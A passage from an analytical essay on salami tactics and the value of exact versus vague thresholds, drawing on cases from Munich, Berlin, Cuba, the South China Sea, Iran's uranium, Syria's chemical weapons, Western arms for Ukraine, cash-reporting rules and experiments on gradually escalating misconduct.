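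Hitler then demanded the Sudetenland, the Czechoslovak borderland that held about three million German speakers and most of the country's fortifications. Britain's chiefs of staff had already advised that nothing Britain or France could do would stop Germany from overrunning Czechoslovakia. In Maass's terms, retaliation had almost no chance of reversing the loss, and it would have meant another world war.

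Chamberlain accepted the transfer of the Sudetenland to Germany in principle when he first met Hitler in September 1938. A week later Hitler insisted on occupying the region by 1 October, and the British cabinet refused. Britain mobilised its fleet and came close to fighting over the speed and manner of a transfer it had already conceded. At Munich, on 29–30 September, the two sides agreed that Germany would occupy the region in stages over ten days. Hitler had called the Sudetenland his last territorial demand in Europe.

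On 15 March 1939 German troops occupied Prague. Chamberlain at first reasoned as he had before, telling the Commons that the state Britain had promised to guarantee after Munich no longer existed because Slovakia had declared independence the previous day. Two days later, in a speech in Birmingham, he asked whether the occupation was the last attack on a small state or a step towards dominating the world by force.

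The main change was in what the British believed about Hitler's aims. Each earlier step was consistent with a Germany that wanted to escape from Versailles and unite German speakers. But the people of Prague were mostly Czechs, and a challenger with limited aims would hardly ever take the city, so taking it revealed far more than the moves into the Rhineland or Austria had. Prague's own value had little to do with the change, since Britain did not try to recover it.

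Britain also changed the form of its commitment. On 31 March, Chamberlain promised Poland all the support in Britain's power if Polish independence was threatened and the Polish government considered it vital to resist. The Polish government now decided when to resist, so the British government could no longer judge whether each new step was worth a war. The promise still left a gap because it covered Poland's independence but not its borders. Hitler was demanding Danzig, a German-speaking city under League protection that wasn't part of Poland.

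British ministers hurried the decision because they were afraid. In mid-March Romania's envoy in London said that Germany had given his country an ultimatum, a claim that turned out to be false or much exaggerated. Ministers also worried that if Poland fell, Germany would be free to fight only in the west. Britain had more modern fighters and radar than at the time of Munich, but Germany had gained Czechoslovakia's weapons and arms factories.

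The guarantee did not deter Hitler. He had learned from Munich too, and on 22 August he told his commanders that the enemies he had met there were "little worms". The next day he made a pact with the Soviet Union, and on 1 September he invaded Poland. Britain and France declared war two days later, although they could not save Poland. Organised Polish resistance ended in early October.

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling contrasted Britain's promise to fight on the beaches, which nobody doubted, with its decision to declare war over Poland, which he called a matter of "policy". Britain fought mainly to prevent further seizures, a motive that is missing from Maass's model.

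### Berlin, 1948–1961

After the war the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each occupied a sector of Berlin, which lay about 100 miles inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The Western powers were committed to staying there. They had a written agreement on three air corridors to the city, but only informal arrangements for the roads and railways.

On 20 March 1948 the Soviet military governor, Vasily Sokolovsky, broke up the council through which the four powers governed Germany. According to *From the Ruins of the Reich* (Botting, 1985), the American diplomat Robert Murphy thought this was the first step in a programme to force the Western powers out of Berlin, and he expected a formal demand for their withdrawal next.

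Smaller obstructions came first. In April, Soviet officials began to insist on inspecting Western military trains. An American who served in Berlin told ADST, an oral-history archive of diplomats, that the Soviets later stopped trains on the pretext that a bridge over the Elbe needed repair. They could have used the same pretext to close the autobahn bridge at any time.

The Soviets also had a grievance, because the Western powers were preparing to create a West German state. On 20 June the Western powers introduced a new currency in their zones, and on 23 June they extended it to West Berlin. The Soviets closed the land and water routes the next day. According to the University of Birmingham's *Cold War History*, the Soviets reasoned that if the Americans wanted a West German state, they would have to give up their enclave in the Soviet zone. On this view, the Western powers were the ones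 changing the status quo.

Some American officials considered leaving, since nobody could defend West Berlin against a serious attack. Murphy warned that withdrawal would be a "Munich of 1948", according to a history excerpted by Dickinson College. The American military governor, General Lucius Clay, wanted to send an armed convoy along the autobahn. He began to assemble 5,000 to 6,000 troops with armour and artillery, according to European Aviation History's *The Berlin Crisis 1948* (2023). The Soviets had 18,000 soldiers in East Berlin and could quickly bring in many more from a force of 300,000, while the Western garrisons in the city had at most 8,500.

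In a telegram of 10 July, Clay argued that Berlin was not worth a war to the Soviet Union, so an attempt to relieve the city would lead to one only if Moscow had already decided to fight. If it had, he reasoned, leaving Berlin would not help, because the pressure would continue elsewhere until the West fought back. He concluded that standing firm was right in either case. The argument is flawed because two governments that do not want a war can still end up in one if a convoy meets a roadblock and somebody shoots.

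On 30 June, Secretary of State George Marshall announced that the United States would stay in Berlin and supply the city by air as far as it could, and President Truman confirmed this the next day, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*. At a meeting on 22 July, Clay said the Soviets would probably stop a convoy but would leave aircraft alone unless they wanted war. Truman then rejected the convoy, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare.

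Soviet engineers could have stopped Clay's column by taking up a bridge, which would have left the Americans to start shooting or turn back. To stop a transport plane, the Soviets would have had to fire first. Altman, whose thesis draws on declassified documents, treats the whole crisis as a contest over which side would have to fire first. In a later article, he argued that this explains the course of the blockade better than the usual account, in which one side convinces the other that it is willing to fight.

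The airlift began on 26 June 1948. The Western powers also cut off trade with the Soviet zone. On 12 May 1949 the Soviets reopened the land and water routes without winning any concession on a West German government, according to HistoryNet. By the end of September 1949, Western aircraft had made 277,569 cargo flights and carried more than 2.3 million tons into the city.

People usually credit this success to firmness, but the historian Daniel Harrington called that only half the story, because the Western powers also sent no convoy and avoided ultimatums (quoted in The Washington Times, 2013). In *The Berlin Crises*, Vasquez and Owsiak (2025) think the main reason the blockade did not lead to war is that neither Truman nor Stalin wanted another one so soon. They see no obvious role for atomic weapons. But that July Truman sent Britain bombers of the type that had dropped the atomic bombs,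 and this may have made Stalin more careful.

George and Smoke (1974) observe in *Deterrence in American foreign policy* that there was no major crisis over Berlin for almost ten years afterwards. Then, in November 1958, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers six months to agree to leave West Berlin, or he would let East Germany control their access. He let the deadline pass and renewed the threat in June 1961. He never attacked the West Berlin garrison. Schelling thought nobody could misunderstand what it was there to resist.

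More than 2.5 million people had left East Germany since 1949, many of them through Berlin. On 13 August 1961, East German police and soldiers began to seal off West Berlin, first with barbed wire and then with a wall. In a speech on 25 July, President Kennedy had said he would defend the Western presence in West Berlin, access to it, and the freedom of its people. The Wall affected none of these. But it violated the older four-power agreements, which covered the whole city, so the declared threshold had been wider than the one that applied in practice.

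The East Germans built the Berlin Wall on their own side of the line. Western troops would have had to enter East Berlin to knock it down, and the East Germans could have rebuilt it a street further back. Kennedy told an aide that a wall was much better than a war. He sent 1,500 soldiers down the autobahn to reassure West Berliners, but left the Wall alone. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling wrote that the United States may have kept to the letter of its obligations, but some people were bound to think that the spirit demanded more.

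Khrushchev dropped his deadline that October, rather than making the larger demand Pericles would have expected. Soviet and American tanks faced each other at a crossing point for a night over the right of American officials to enter East Berlin, and then both sides pulled back. The pressure didn't end at once, and Soviet aircraft harassed Western flights early in 1962. But the Wall had stopped the loss of people, which removed much of the reason for pushing further. A concession seems to have helped end this series because the challenger's most urgent need was limited.

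### Cuba, 1962

The United States tolerated growing Soviet involvement in Cuba before October 1962. Fidel Castro's government made a trade agreement with the Soviet Union in 1960 and soon received Soviet weapons. An American-backed invasion by Cuban exiles failed in April 1961. On 29 August 1962, an American spy plane photographed anti-aircraft missile sites on the island.

On 4 September, Kennedy said that "the gravest issues would arise" if Cuba acquired offensive ground-to-ground missiles or hosted Soviet bases or organised combat forces. A week later, the Soviet government said it had no need to station such missiles outside its own territory. The first missiles reached Cuba within days. An American plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October, and Kennedy saw the photographs two days later.

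Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, doubted that the missiles changed the military balance much. Kennedy remarked that he should have said the month before that the United States did not care. But he had said the United States would not accept them, and he thought the danger would grow if the Soviets went ahead and he did nothing. The value of the slice therefore mattered less to him than what the Soviets would learn if he gave it up.

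Kennedy's advisers considered air strikes and an invasion. He chose a naval blockade of Cuba, which he called a quarantine, and it took effect on 24 October. A Soviet captain then had to either turn back or provoke a clash in waters where the American navy was far stronger. Moscow did not try to widen the dispute. According to *The Art of Commitment*, it treated the crisis as a Caribbean matter, and its language seemed designed to dismantle a commitment to Cuba that had never been complete.

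On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy gave a conditional public promise not to invade Cuba, and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy did not enforce everything on his September list. About 41,000 Soviet troops were on the island, several times the American estimate, and the United States did not insist that all of them leave.

Soviet records available since the 1990s support part of Schelling's view of Cuba as a series of steps that went too far. Khrushchev misjudged Kennedy, expecting the Americans to complain and then tolerate the missiles, as he had tolerated theirs in Turkey.

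The missile deployment, however, was one large step. Soviet leaders approved all of it in May and June 1962, months before Kennedy stated his limit, and planned to send dozens of missiles with a small army to protect them. They hid the operation and meant to reveal it in November, when it would be too late to stop. Cuban envoys urged Khrushchev to announce the plan openly, but he refused. This secrecy suggests that Soviet leaders suspected there was a limit and hoped to pass it before anyone noticed. Schelling's account fits the trade deals, weapons and anti-aircraft sites of 1960–62 better than it fits the missiles.

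### The South China Sea since 2012

China claims almost all of the South China Sea, and several of its neighbours claim parts of it. The main commitment at stake in China's dispute with the Philippines is the defence treaty that the United States and the Philippines signed in 1951. Each country promised to act if the other suffered an armed attack in the Pacific, including one on its armed forces, public vessels or aircraft, or on island territories under its jurisdiction.

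Three things about this promise have been in doubt. The first was whether "the Pacific" includes the South China Sea. The United States said in 2019 that it does, and in 2023 the two allies issued guidelines confirming this and adding that the treaty protects coast guards. The second is whether the treaty covers disputed reefs and shoals, since Washington takes no position on who owns them. The third is how much violence counts as an "armed attack". Chinese ships mostly use water cannon, blocking and ramming.

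Scarborough Shoal lies about 124 nautical miles from Luzon, the main Philippine island. In April 2012, a Philippine warship tried to arrest Chinese fishermen there, and Chinese government ships intervened. In June, American diplomats believed they had arranged for both sides to leave. The Philippine ships left in bad weather, while Chinese ships stayed or soon came back. Beijing denies agreeing to leave. Manila could not expel the Chinese ships alone, and its ally, the United States, saw no armed attack, so in January 2013 the Philippines began a case under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

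At the end of that year, Good Authority predicted that small steps would not be enough to give China regional dominance, and that physically occupying islands would surely look like a break with the past. Between late 2013 and 2015, China instead dredged sand onto seven reefs it already held in the Spratly Islands, making about 3,200 acres of new land without seizing anything from a rival. President Xi Jinping said in September 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the islands, but by 2018 it had put missiles on some of them.

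American warships sailed past the new islands to assert their right to do so. But dredging is not an armed attack, and sinking a dredger would have meant starting a war to stop construction. In January 2017 Rex Tillerson, soon to be secretary of state, told the Senate that the island-building had to stop and that the United States would deny China access to the islands. Altman cited this as an example of relying too much on coercion. He suggested asking which side could make the better move without the other's consent, and by then China had already made its move by building the islands.

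On 12 July 2016, the tribunal found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights to resources across most of the sea, and held that China had unlawfully stopped Filipinos from fishing at Scarborough Shoal. It did not decide who owns the shoal, because it had no power to rule on sovereignty. China rejected the ruling, and the tribunal could not enforce it.

The most serious violence came at Second Thomas Shoal, where the Philippines had run an old warship aground in 1999 and kept marines on board as a tripwire. In May 2024 President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said that if a deliberate act killed a Filipino, it would be very close to an act of war. On 17 June, Chinese coastguards carrying knives and axes boarded Philippine navy boats on a supply mission, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. One senior Philippine official said the incident was probably "a misunderstanding or an accident", but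 the defence secretary soon contradicted him and called it a deliberate use of force. The two countries then made a provisional arrangement for supplying the ship, and the Philippines did not invoke its defence treaty with the United States.

China kept up its pressure at Scarborough Shoal. In 2025 it approved a nature reserve there, which Philippine officials called a pretext for occupation. In April 2026 Chinese sailors put up a 352-metre floating barrier near the shoal's entrance, but it was soon gone, according to UA.News' *China conducts combat-readiness patrols near Scarborough Shoal*. In June, Zheng (2026) reported in *China and Philippines in rare naval stand-off near disputed Scarborough Shoal* that the Chinese and Philippine navies had confronted each other directly as an exercise involving the Philippines, the United States and other partners ended. A week later, Chinese vessels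 shadowed joint American and Philippine drills near the shoal, according to Zhang (2026) in *PLA vessels shadow US-Philippine drills in South China Sea near disputed shoal*.

On 23 and 24 July, Chinese coastguards fired water cannon at Philippine government ships bringing fuel to fishermen. Each government blamed the other, as Wang (2026) reported in *Beijing and Manila trade blame over second day of Scarborough Shoal clashes*. Chinese ships were near another fuel mission on 27 October but did not interfere. Forty to fifty Filipino boats were already fishing in the area, according to *Chinese ships seen near PH fuel distribution to fishermen at Scarborough Shoal* (2026), so China's control is incomplete.

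Three days later China announced new naval and air patrols around Scarborough. Its coast guard called its own patrols there "a necessary countermeasure" to Philippine provocations. ABC Color's *China realiza patrullas en zonas disputadas con Filipinas* (2026) adds that three coast guard ships had recently practised using water cannon and boarding a foreign fishing boat near Second Thomas and another shoal.

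The series of small steps continues because both sides can sustain it. China can add a patrol or a barrier without firing a shot, and the Philippines can send another fuel ship. This way Manila doesn't give up its claim and Washington avoids a war over a shoal. China does not appear to have started building an island at Scarborough. The incidents there in 2026 involved ships and barriers, with no reported dredging. American officials told reporters in 2016 that President Obama had warned Xi against building an island there. The warning may have worked, or China may have decided that it could control the shoal well enough without one.

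### Why did some of the series stop?

The defenders did best where they found a response between war and acquiescence that left the other side to fire first.

| Step | What undoing it by force would have taken | What the defender did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhineland, 1936 | Marching into Germany | Protested | German troops stayed |
| Berlin blockade, 1948 | Sending troops through the Soviet zone | Flew in supplies | Soviets reopened the routes after nearly 11 months |
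| Berlin Wall, 1961 | Entering East Berlin | Reinforced West Berlin | Wall stood until 1989 |
| Missiles in Cuba, 1962 | Bombing or invading the island | Blockaded it and bargained | Soviets removed the missiles |
| Scarborough Shoal, 2012 | Driving off Chinese government ships | Went to a tribunal | Chinese ships remain |

In the Berlin blockade and the Cuban missile crisis, the defender acted before the challenger had secured its gain. West Berlin still needed supplies every day, and the missile sites were unfinished. In the Rhineland, at the Berlin Wall and at Scarborough Shoal, the challenger was already in place and would keep its gain if the defender did nothing.

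The challenger's aims also mattered. Berlin grew calmer after the Western powers let the Wall stand, whereas Hitler went on to occupy Prague after he was given the Sudetenland. Chamberlain erred less in conceding something than in believing that Hitler would be satisfied. Local military strength explains less than one might expect, since the Western powers held on in Berlin while badly outnumbered.

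Four campaigns are too few to show which of these differences explains the outcomes. There are almost as many plausible explanations as cases, and the crises over Berlin and Cuba carried a risk of nuclear war, while nuclear weapons did not exist when Hitler marched into the Rhineland. The cases are also famous because the series of small steps ran long or ended in a crisis. Few accounts of salami tactics mention July 1934, when Austrian Nazis murdered their chancellor in an attempted coup, Mussolini moved troops to the border, and Hitler disowned the plotters. Hitler then left Austria formally independent for almost four more years.

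## Do exactly stated thresholds hold better than vague ones?

Kennedy found it hard to tolerate Soviet missiles in Cuba because he had publicly ruled them out a month earlier. A vaguer statement would have been easier to abandon.

The main argument for exact thresholds is that they hold better because the challenger knows what to avoid and everyone can see if the defender fails to act. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, defended exact lines at the UN General Assembly on 27 September 2012. "Red lines prevent war", he said, according to a United Nations summary of the speech. He credited NATO's red line with half a century of peace in Europe, and suggested that a clear line might have stopped Iraq from invading Kuwait.

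In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, the political scientist Lebovic (2016) argued against explicit lines. An explicit line can lead the other side to believe it may safely move right up to the line, and can force the defender to fight mainly to protect its own credibility. The Obama administration had singled out uranium enrichment above 90 per cent as the decisive sign that Iran was building a bomb, and the Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank, similarly worried that this gave the impression that the United States would tolerate other weapons work, such as designing a warhead.

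Suppose a challenger can take up to 100 steps and gains one unit from each, but loses everything if it crosses the line at which the defender responds. If the challenger knows the line is at exactly 50, it takes 50 steps. If it knows only that the line is somewhere between 40 and 60, it does best to stop at 40, ten steps sooner, because going on to 50 carries an even chance of losing everything.

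But now suppose the challenger thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that the defender is bluffing. Trying to take everything is then worth 45 on average, which is more than the 40 it can safely take under the vague line but less than the 50 it can safely take under the exact one. It therefore gambles only against the vague line, because under the exact one it has more to lose. The example also assumes that the challenger moves only once. If it can make low-risk, deniable probes, it can find out roughly where a vague line lies before it stakes much.

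### Iran's uranium

Power stations usually run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while bombs usually need about 90 per cent. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach 90. In his speech, Netanyahu drew a red line across a cartoon of a bomb and said Iran must not collect enough 20 per cent uranium to make one bomb after further enrichment.

The drawing confused many viewers, who took the line to mean 90 per cent of the way to a bomb, according to a Washington Institute commentary. The quantity was also less exact than it looked. BICOM, a British organisation that follows Israeli affairs, put one bomb's worth at 225 kg of uranium enriched to 20 per cent, while the Arms Control Association's *The August IAEA Report on Iran* (2013) put it at 240 to 250 kg. At the time, Iran needed almost two months to produce the 25 kg between the lowest and highest figures.

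Kimball, Thielmann and Davenport (2012), in *Netanyahu's Iran Nuclear Timeline*, reconstructed the calculation behind the speech. Iran had 91.4 kg of uranium enriched to 20 per cent in August 2012 and was making 14.8 kg a month, so it would reach the line around May 2013. They objected that this assumed Iran would stop turning the uranium into reactor fuel.

Iran did not stop. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) weighed the material and counted the machines, so the change over the next year is well documented. Most of the figures below come from two IAEA reports, both titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2012, 2013). A cascade is a group of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium gas.

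| | August 2012 | August 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent uranium made so far | 189.4 kg | 372.5 kg |
| 20 per cent uranium still held as gas | 91.4 kg | 185.8 kg |
| Uranium enriched up to 5 per cent made so far | 6,876 kg | 9,704 kg |
| Complete cascades at the main plant | 55 | 95 |

By August 2013, Iran had made far more 20 per cent enriched uranium gas than one bomb would need. But it had fed 185.1 kg of the gas into a plant that turned it into an oxide for reactor fuel, and kept the remaining stock below every estimate of the line. Over the previous three months it made 48.5 kg, but the stock grew by only 3.8 kg. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2013) called this the first explicit effort to hold off on major additions to the stock, but also "largely symbolic", since Iran could turn the oxide back into gas fairly easily.

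Israelis disagreed about whether to count the converted uranium. In April 2013, Amos Yadlin, a former chief of military intelligence, told a conference that Iran had crossed the line. Netanyahu insisted that it had not, as reported in The Forward's *Benjamin Netanyahu Insists Iran Hasn’t Crossed Israel’s Nuclear Red Line*. A defender that does not want to fight has a reason to leave the converted uranium out of the count.

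Meanwhile, Iran was installing centrifuges, which the line did not cover. Another Washington Institute analysis found that Iran now had so many that its much larger stock of 3.5 per cent uranium had become crucial to any rush to build a bomb. A cap on 20 per cent uranium would therefore do much less to prevent one. Lebovic agreed that adding to the 20 per cent stock was no more dangerous than adding centrifuges.

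Netanyahu could fairly say that Iran had respected his line, but it is less clear that Iran did so because of his threat. Iran had already converted about half of its 20 per cent uranium by August 2012, before he gave the speech, and it had a research reactor that used the fuel. The threat may explain why Iran converted so much in 2013, when the stock was nearing the limit.

Israel had also drawn and abandoned earlier lines. JTA's *Israel’s ever-shifting red lines, and what’s missing from the Iran debate* quotes the political scientist Graham Allison, who listed several, beginning with converting uranium and producing low-enriched fuel. Each time Iran crossed one, he wrote, Israel "retreated to the next". The retreats were easy to count because the lines were fairly precise.

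An interim deal in November 2013 dealt with Iran's stock of 20 per cent enriched uranium, and by September 2014 the IAEA reported that Iran had none left in gas form. The full agreement of July 2015 capped the level of enrichment, limited the stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kg, cut the number of centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, and gave inspectors wide access. A third Washington Institute article had recommended a similar approach, drawing several lines to close every route to a weapon.

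The limits in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal held fairly well while both sides kept to it. In November 2016, inspectors found that Iran had 130.1 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors need, against a limit of 130 tonnes. Nobody threatened war over the excess, and Iran shipped it abroad. Iran began exceeding the limits openly only after the United States had left the deal and restored sanctions.

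By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Brewer and Miller (2021), in *A Redline for Iran?*, estimated that Iran could make enough material for a bomb in about a month, and urged Washington to decide which further advances it would use force to stop. An American envoy had said only that the United States would not sit idly by if Iran got "too close for comfort".

In mid-2022 Iran had about 43 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, roughly enough for one bomb if enriched further. Netanyahu had marked this point on his cartoon, although he was out of office when Iran reached it. Israel did not openly bomb Iran's enrichment plants until June 2025, when the United States joined in. By then Iran had about 440 kg, enough for as many as ten bombs, according to the IAEA's director general in Castanet's *UN nuclear chief tells AP Iran isn't actively enriching uranium*.

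The threshold Israel acted on was therefore well above the one it had declared, if it depended on the amount of enriched uranium at all. Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences and Iran's ally Hezbollah in 2024, so an attack in 2025 was much less risky than before. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. Their officials gave several reasons, including Iran's nuclear programme, its missiles and its violent suppression of protests, so the war is poor evidence that they were enforcing a limit on uranium.

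The bombing also removed the means of checking any such limit. Even if a government announced an exact new one, nobody outside Iran could tell whether Iran had crossed it. Inspectors have been unable to verify where 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium is, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). They visited one power station in September 2026 but none of the other sites. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026).

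### Chemical weapons in Syria

President Obama's line on Syria was much looser. On 20 August 2012 he told reporters that he would change his calculations if he saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". Lebovic points out that he did not specify how much would count, how certain the evidence had to be, or what the United States would do.

Reports of small chemical attacks followed. One, at Khan al-Assal near Aleppo in March 2013, killed around two dozen people, and the government and the rebels blamed each other. In April the White House said intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. Obama asked for more evidence. In June the White House said it was now confident, estimated that chemical attacks had killed 100 to 150 people, and promised the rebels more help.

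These months fit the pattern of salami tactics well. Each attack was too small to be obviously "a whole bunch", and uncertainty about who was responsible gave Washington a reason to wait. The Syrian government may have been testing the threat, or its commanders may have used sarin for local military reasons without thinking much about Obama.

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs around Damascus. The American government counted 1,429 dead, although some other counts were in the hundreds. Obama said he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress, which soon looked likely to refuse. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria agreed, and by June 2014 it had handed over all of the roughly 1,300 tonnes it had declared.

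Critics of Obama think the threat failed, because Syria killed hundreds of people with a weapon he had warned it not to use, and he did not strike. Lebovic notes that this exposed Obama to the charge that he had undercut American credibility well beyond Syria. Obama's defenders reply that air strikes could not have destroyed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and that Syria would not have surrendered them without the threat.

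Both sides have a point, because they are judging different threats. The warning of August 2012 failed to deter chemical attacks. The threat of air strikes a year later, which was meant to change what Syria was already doing, succeeded for a while.

A more exact line would probably have helped in the spring of 2013, when officials in Washington were still arguing over small attacks and uncertain evidence. It would have made much less difference after the Ghouta attack, which crossed the line on any reasonable reading. Obama hesitated then because he lacked support at home and feared being drawn into the war, and a more exact line would not have changed either reason.

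The disarmament deal was exact about the stocks that Syria declared, but government forces soon turned to chlorine, a common industrial chemical outside those stocks. Using it as a weapon was still illegal, but Syria could hardly give up all its chlorine, and chlorine attacks usually killed fewer people than sarin attacks. Syria had also kept some sarin or the ability to make it. When its forces killed more than 80 people with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, President Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at an airbase within days, though he had set no numerical threshold beforehand.

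### Western arms for Ukraine

Although Russia started the war in Ukraine, it was the defender on the question of Western arms, since it was trying to deter other countries from sending them. When Putin launched the full-scale invasion in February 2022, he warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen before, but he did not say what counted as interference.

The United States and its allies went ahead with military aid to Ukraine in stages. They sent guided rockets with a range of about 80 km in mid-2022. That September, Russia's foreign ministry warned more precisely that supplying longer-range missiles would cross a red line. The allies promised tanks in January 2023, and American longer-range missiles reached Ukraine that October, at first in a shorter-range version. F-16 fighters arrived in the summer of 2024. In November 2024, President Biden let Ukraine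 fire the longer-range missiles into Russia.

Many analysts concluded that Russia had been bluffing. Governments often tolerate things they have called unacceptable, and a government that knows its enemies fear escalation has good reason to exaggerate. In their view, the West took Russia's threats too seriously, and the resulting slow deliveries gave Russia time to dig defensive lines and move aircraft out of range.

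Others think the slow pace kept Russia from escalating. The political scientist Janice Gross Stein (2023) described the American approach as "learning by doing". Washington sent a weapon, watched how Moscow reacted, and then considered the next one. No single delivery was a big enough change to justify attacking a NATO country. If the West had sent everything in March 2022, Russia might have reacted very differently.

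The deliveries alone don't show whether Russia was bluffing or the West was wearing it down, because Russia would have let each small step pass in either case. Large, sudden steps are more informative. In September 2022 Putin declared the region of Kherson part of Russia and promised to defend Russian territory by all available means. Ukraine retook the regional capital six weeks later, and in August 2024 it invaded Russia itself. Russia did not use nuclear weapons either time, which supports the view that it was bluffing, at least about territory. But Ukraine carried out these operations, so they are weaker evidence of how Russia would have responded to a sudden move by NATO.

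Russia did respond to the Western steps. In the week that Ukraine first fired the longer-range American missiles into Russia, Putin loosened Russia's published conditions for using nuclear weapons and launched a new type of ballistic missile at the city of Dnipro. Because his earlier threats were vague, he could respond in this limited way without clearly going back on his word.

The boundary that held best was "no NATO troops in the fighting", not a limit on missile range. NATO refused to enforce a no-fly zone in March 2022, and by the end of 2024 none of its members had openly sent combat units to Ukraine. Schelling thought enemies could find this sort of line without negotiating, whereas nothing special distinguishes a missile that flies 80 km from one that flies 150 km.

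### Ten thousand dollars

American banks must report to the government when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. People who want to avoid a report can deposit $9,000 today and $9,000 tomorrow. A lower limit would not solve this, since they would deposit smaller amounts.

Congress responded in 1986 by creating a separate crime, structuring, which means splitting up transactions to avoid the report. The offence has no minimum deposit and depends on the customer's purpose, which can be difficult to prove. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash to pay part of it. When he learned of the reporting rule, he went from bank to bank buying cheques for just under $10,000 each. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew splitting the money was illegal. Congress removed that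 requirement the same year.

The broader offence also caught innocent people. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined 278 structuring investigations in which the tax agency had seized property. In about nine out of ten, the owners had earned the money legally. Some small businesses bank their takings often, so their deposits can stay below $10,000 and look like structuring.

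Tax records show a strong tendency for people to stay just below an exact threshold. In *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem (2013) studied Pakistan's income tax, which charged people a higher rate on their entire income once it passed certain levels. For example, if the rate rose from 5 to 7 per cent above 100,000 rupees, someone who reported 100,001 would pay about 2,000 rupees more than someone who reported 100,000. Anyone who earned between 100,000 and about 102,150 would be better off reporting 100,000.

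Kleven and Waseem found a large cluster of taxpayers just below these levels and unusually few just above. Yet among those who would have gained by reporting less, about 90 per cent of wage earners and 50 to 80 per cent of the self-employed did not adjust. Many probably did not know the rule or could not easily change their income. A government that runs a nuclear programme watches the limits on it far more closely than the average taxpayer watches tax thresholds, so it is more likely to stop just short of them.

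In *Sum-threshold attacks* (2023), the blogger TsviBT described the general pattern. Alice sends Bob a list of 100 numbers, each slightly distorted by random noise, and someone who intercepts the list wants to raise the total without Bob noticing. Adding 100 to one number would be obvious. Adding 1 to every number raises the total just as much, but each change looks like noise. The same thing happens when thousands of computers overwhelm a website with ordinary requests, because the owner cannot tell which visitors to block.

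A reader suggested that this was just salami slicing. TsviBT thought the match was close but noted that the small pushes can all come at once and need not move anything gradually along a slope. Another reader pointed out that Bob could catch the attack if he guessed its aim. If the noise typically shifts each number by about 1, it will shift the total by only about 10, so an extra 100 stands out. But it is hard for Bob to know which total to check. A reader who works in financial auditing said that auditors already handle this problem in accounts, where they must judge whether misstatements matter in aggregate even when each one is too small to matter by itself.

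### When did exactness help?

Exact limits held best where the response to a small breach was also small. A bank that receives $10,001 has no reason to overlook the extra dollar, because filing a form takes little effort and looks reasonable. By contrast, Israel's only announced response to the kilogram of uranium that crossed its limit was to start a war. The heavy-water limit held at 130 tonnes partly because Iran could correct the excess without anyone having to decide whether to attack.

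It also mattered whether the number measured what the defender cared about. Israel cared how quickly Iran could build a bomb, which depended on its centrifuges and other uranium as well as the 20 per cent stock. Netanyahu's line held, but Iran still got closer to a bomb. The 2015 agreement covered more of the ways Iran could do this and had inspectors to check them, so Iran had fewer ways to make up for what it had given up. But the agreement still depended on both governments wanting to keep it.

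In Syria, an exact inventory led to the removal of most of the declared weapons but shifted the killing towards chlorine. In the United States, without the vaguer offence of structuring, the $10,000 rule would have done little against people willing to make several trips to the bank. That offence closed the gap, but it required the authorities to judge people's motives, which they often got wrong.

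These cases are weaker evidence about exact threats than about exact limits. Netanyahu, Obama and Putin all left it unclear how they would respond, so the cases don't show whether a precisely stated punishment that the defender could bear to carry out would have held better.

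## What can a defender do against small steps?

An exact limit lets both sides see a small breach, but the defender still has to deal with it. It has five main options. It can count breaches from a fixed starting point, answer each with something equally small, make each one carry a risk of war, physically block the challenger, or tolerate some steps and save its effort for others. NATO has recently had to consider all five, because drones and missiles from the war in Ukraine keep entering its airspace.

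### Counting from a fixed starting point

The parent would not have been worn down if they had kept comparing the child at the waterside with a dry child on the bank. A government can make the same kind of comparison by choosing a date and adding up every reef, patrol and fence since then.

A well-known set of experiments seemed to show how easily people fail to do this. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, asked 76 people to check estimates of the money in jars of pennies. In each of 16 rounds, participants saw a photograph of a jar with an estimate below it, and either rejected the estimate or signed a statement that it was within 10 per cent of the true amount. If they signed, they earned 4 per cent of the estimate. One time in ten, the computer checked the jar and took $5 from anyone who had signed for an estimate outside the limit.

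The jars always held about $10. Half the participants, the abrupt group, saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to $14. For the other half, the gradual group, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in round 11. From then on both groups saw the same figures, but the gradual group approved 52 per cent of them and the abrupt group 24 per cent. In round 11, the gradual group's approval rate was 26 per cent and the abrupt group's was 3 per cent. The gradual estimates had passed the 10 per cent limit in round four.

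In a second experiment, 74 people checked estimates of the money in a jar for 12 rounds, then made their own estimates and were paid for accuracy. In the last two rounds of checking, the gradual group approved 43 per cent of the inflated estimates and the abrupt group 12 per cent. The gradual group's own estimates averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23. The slow rise had apparently changed what people believed, though their estimates were still well below $14.

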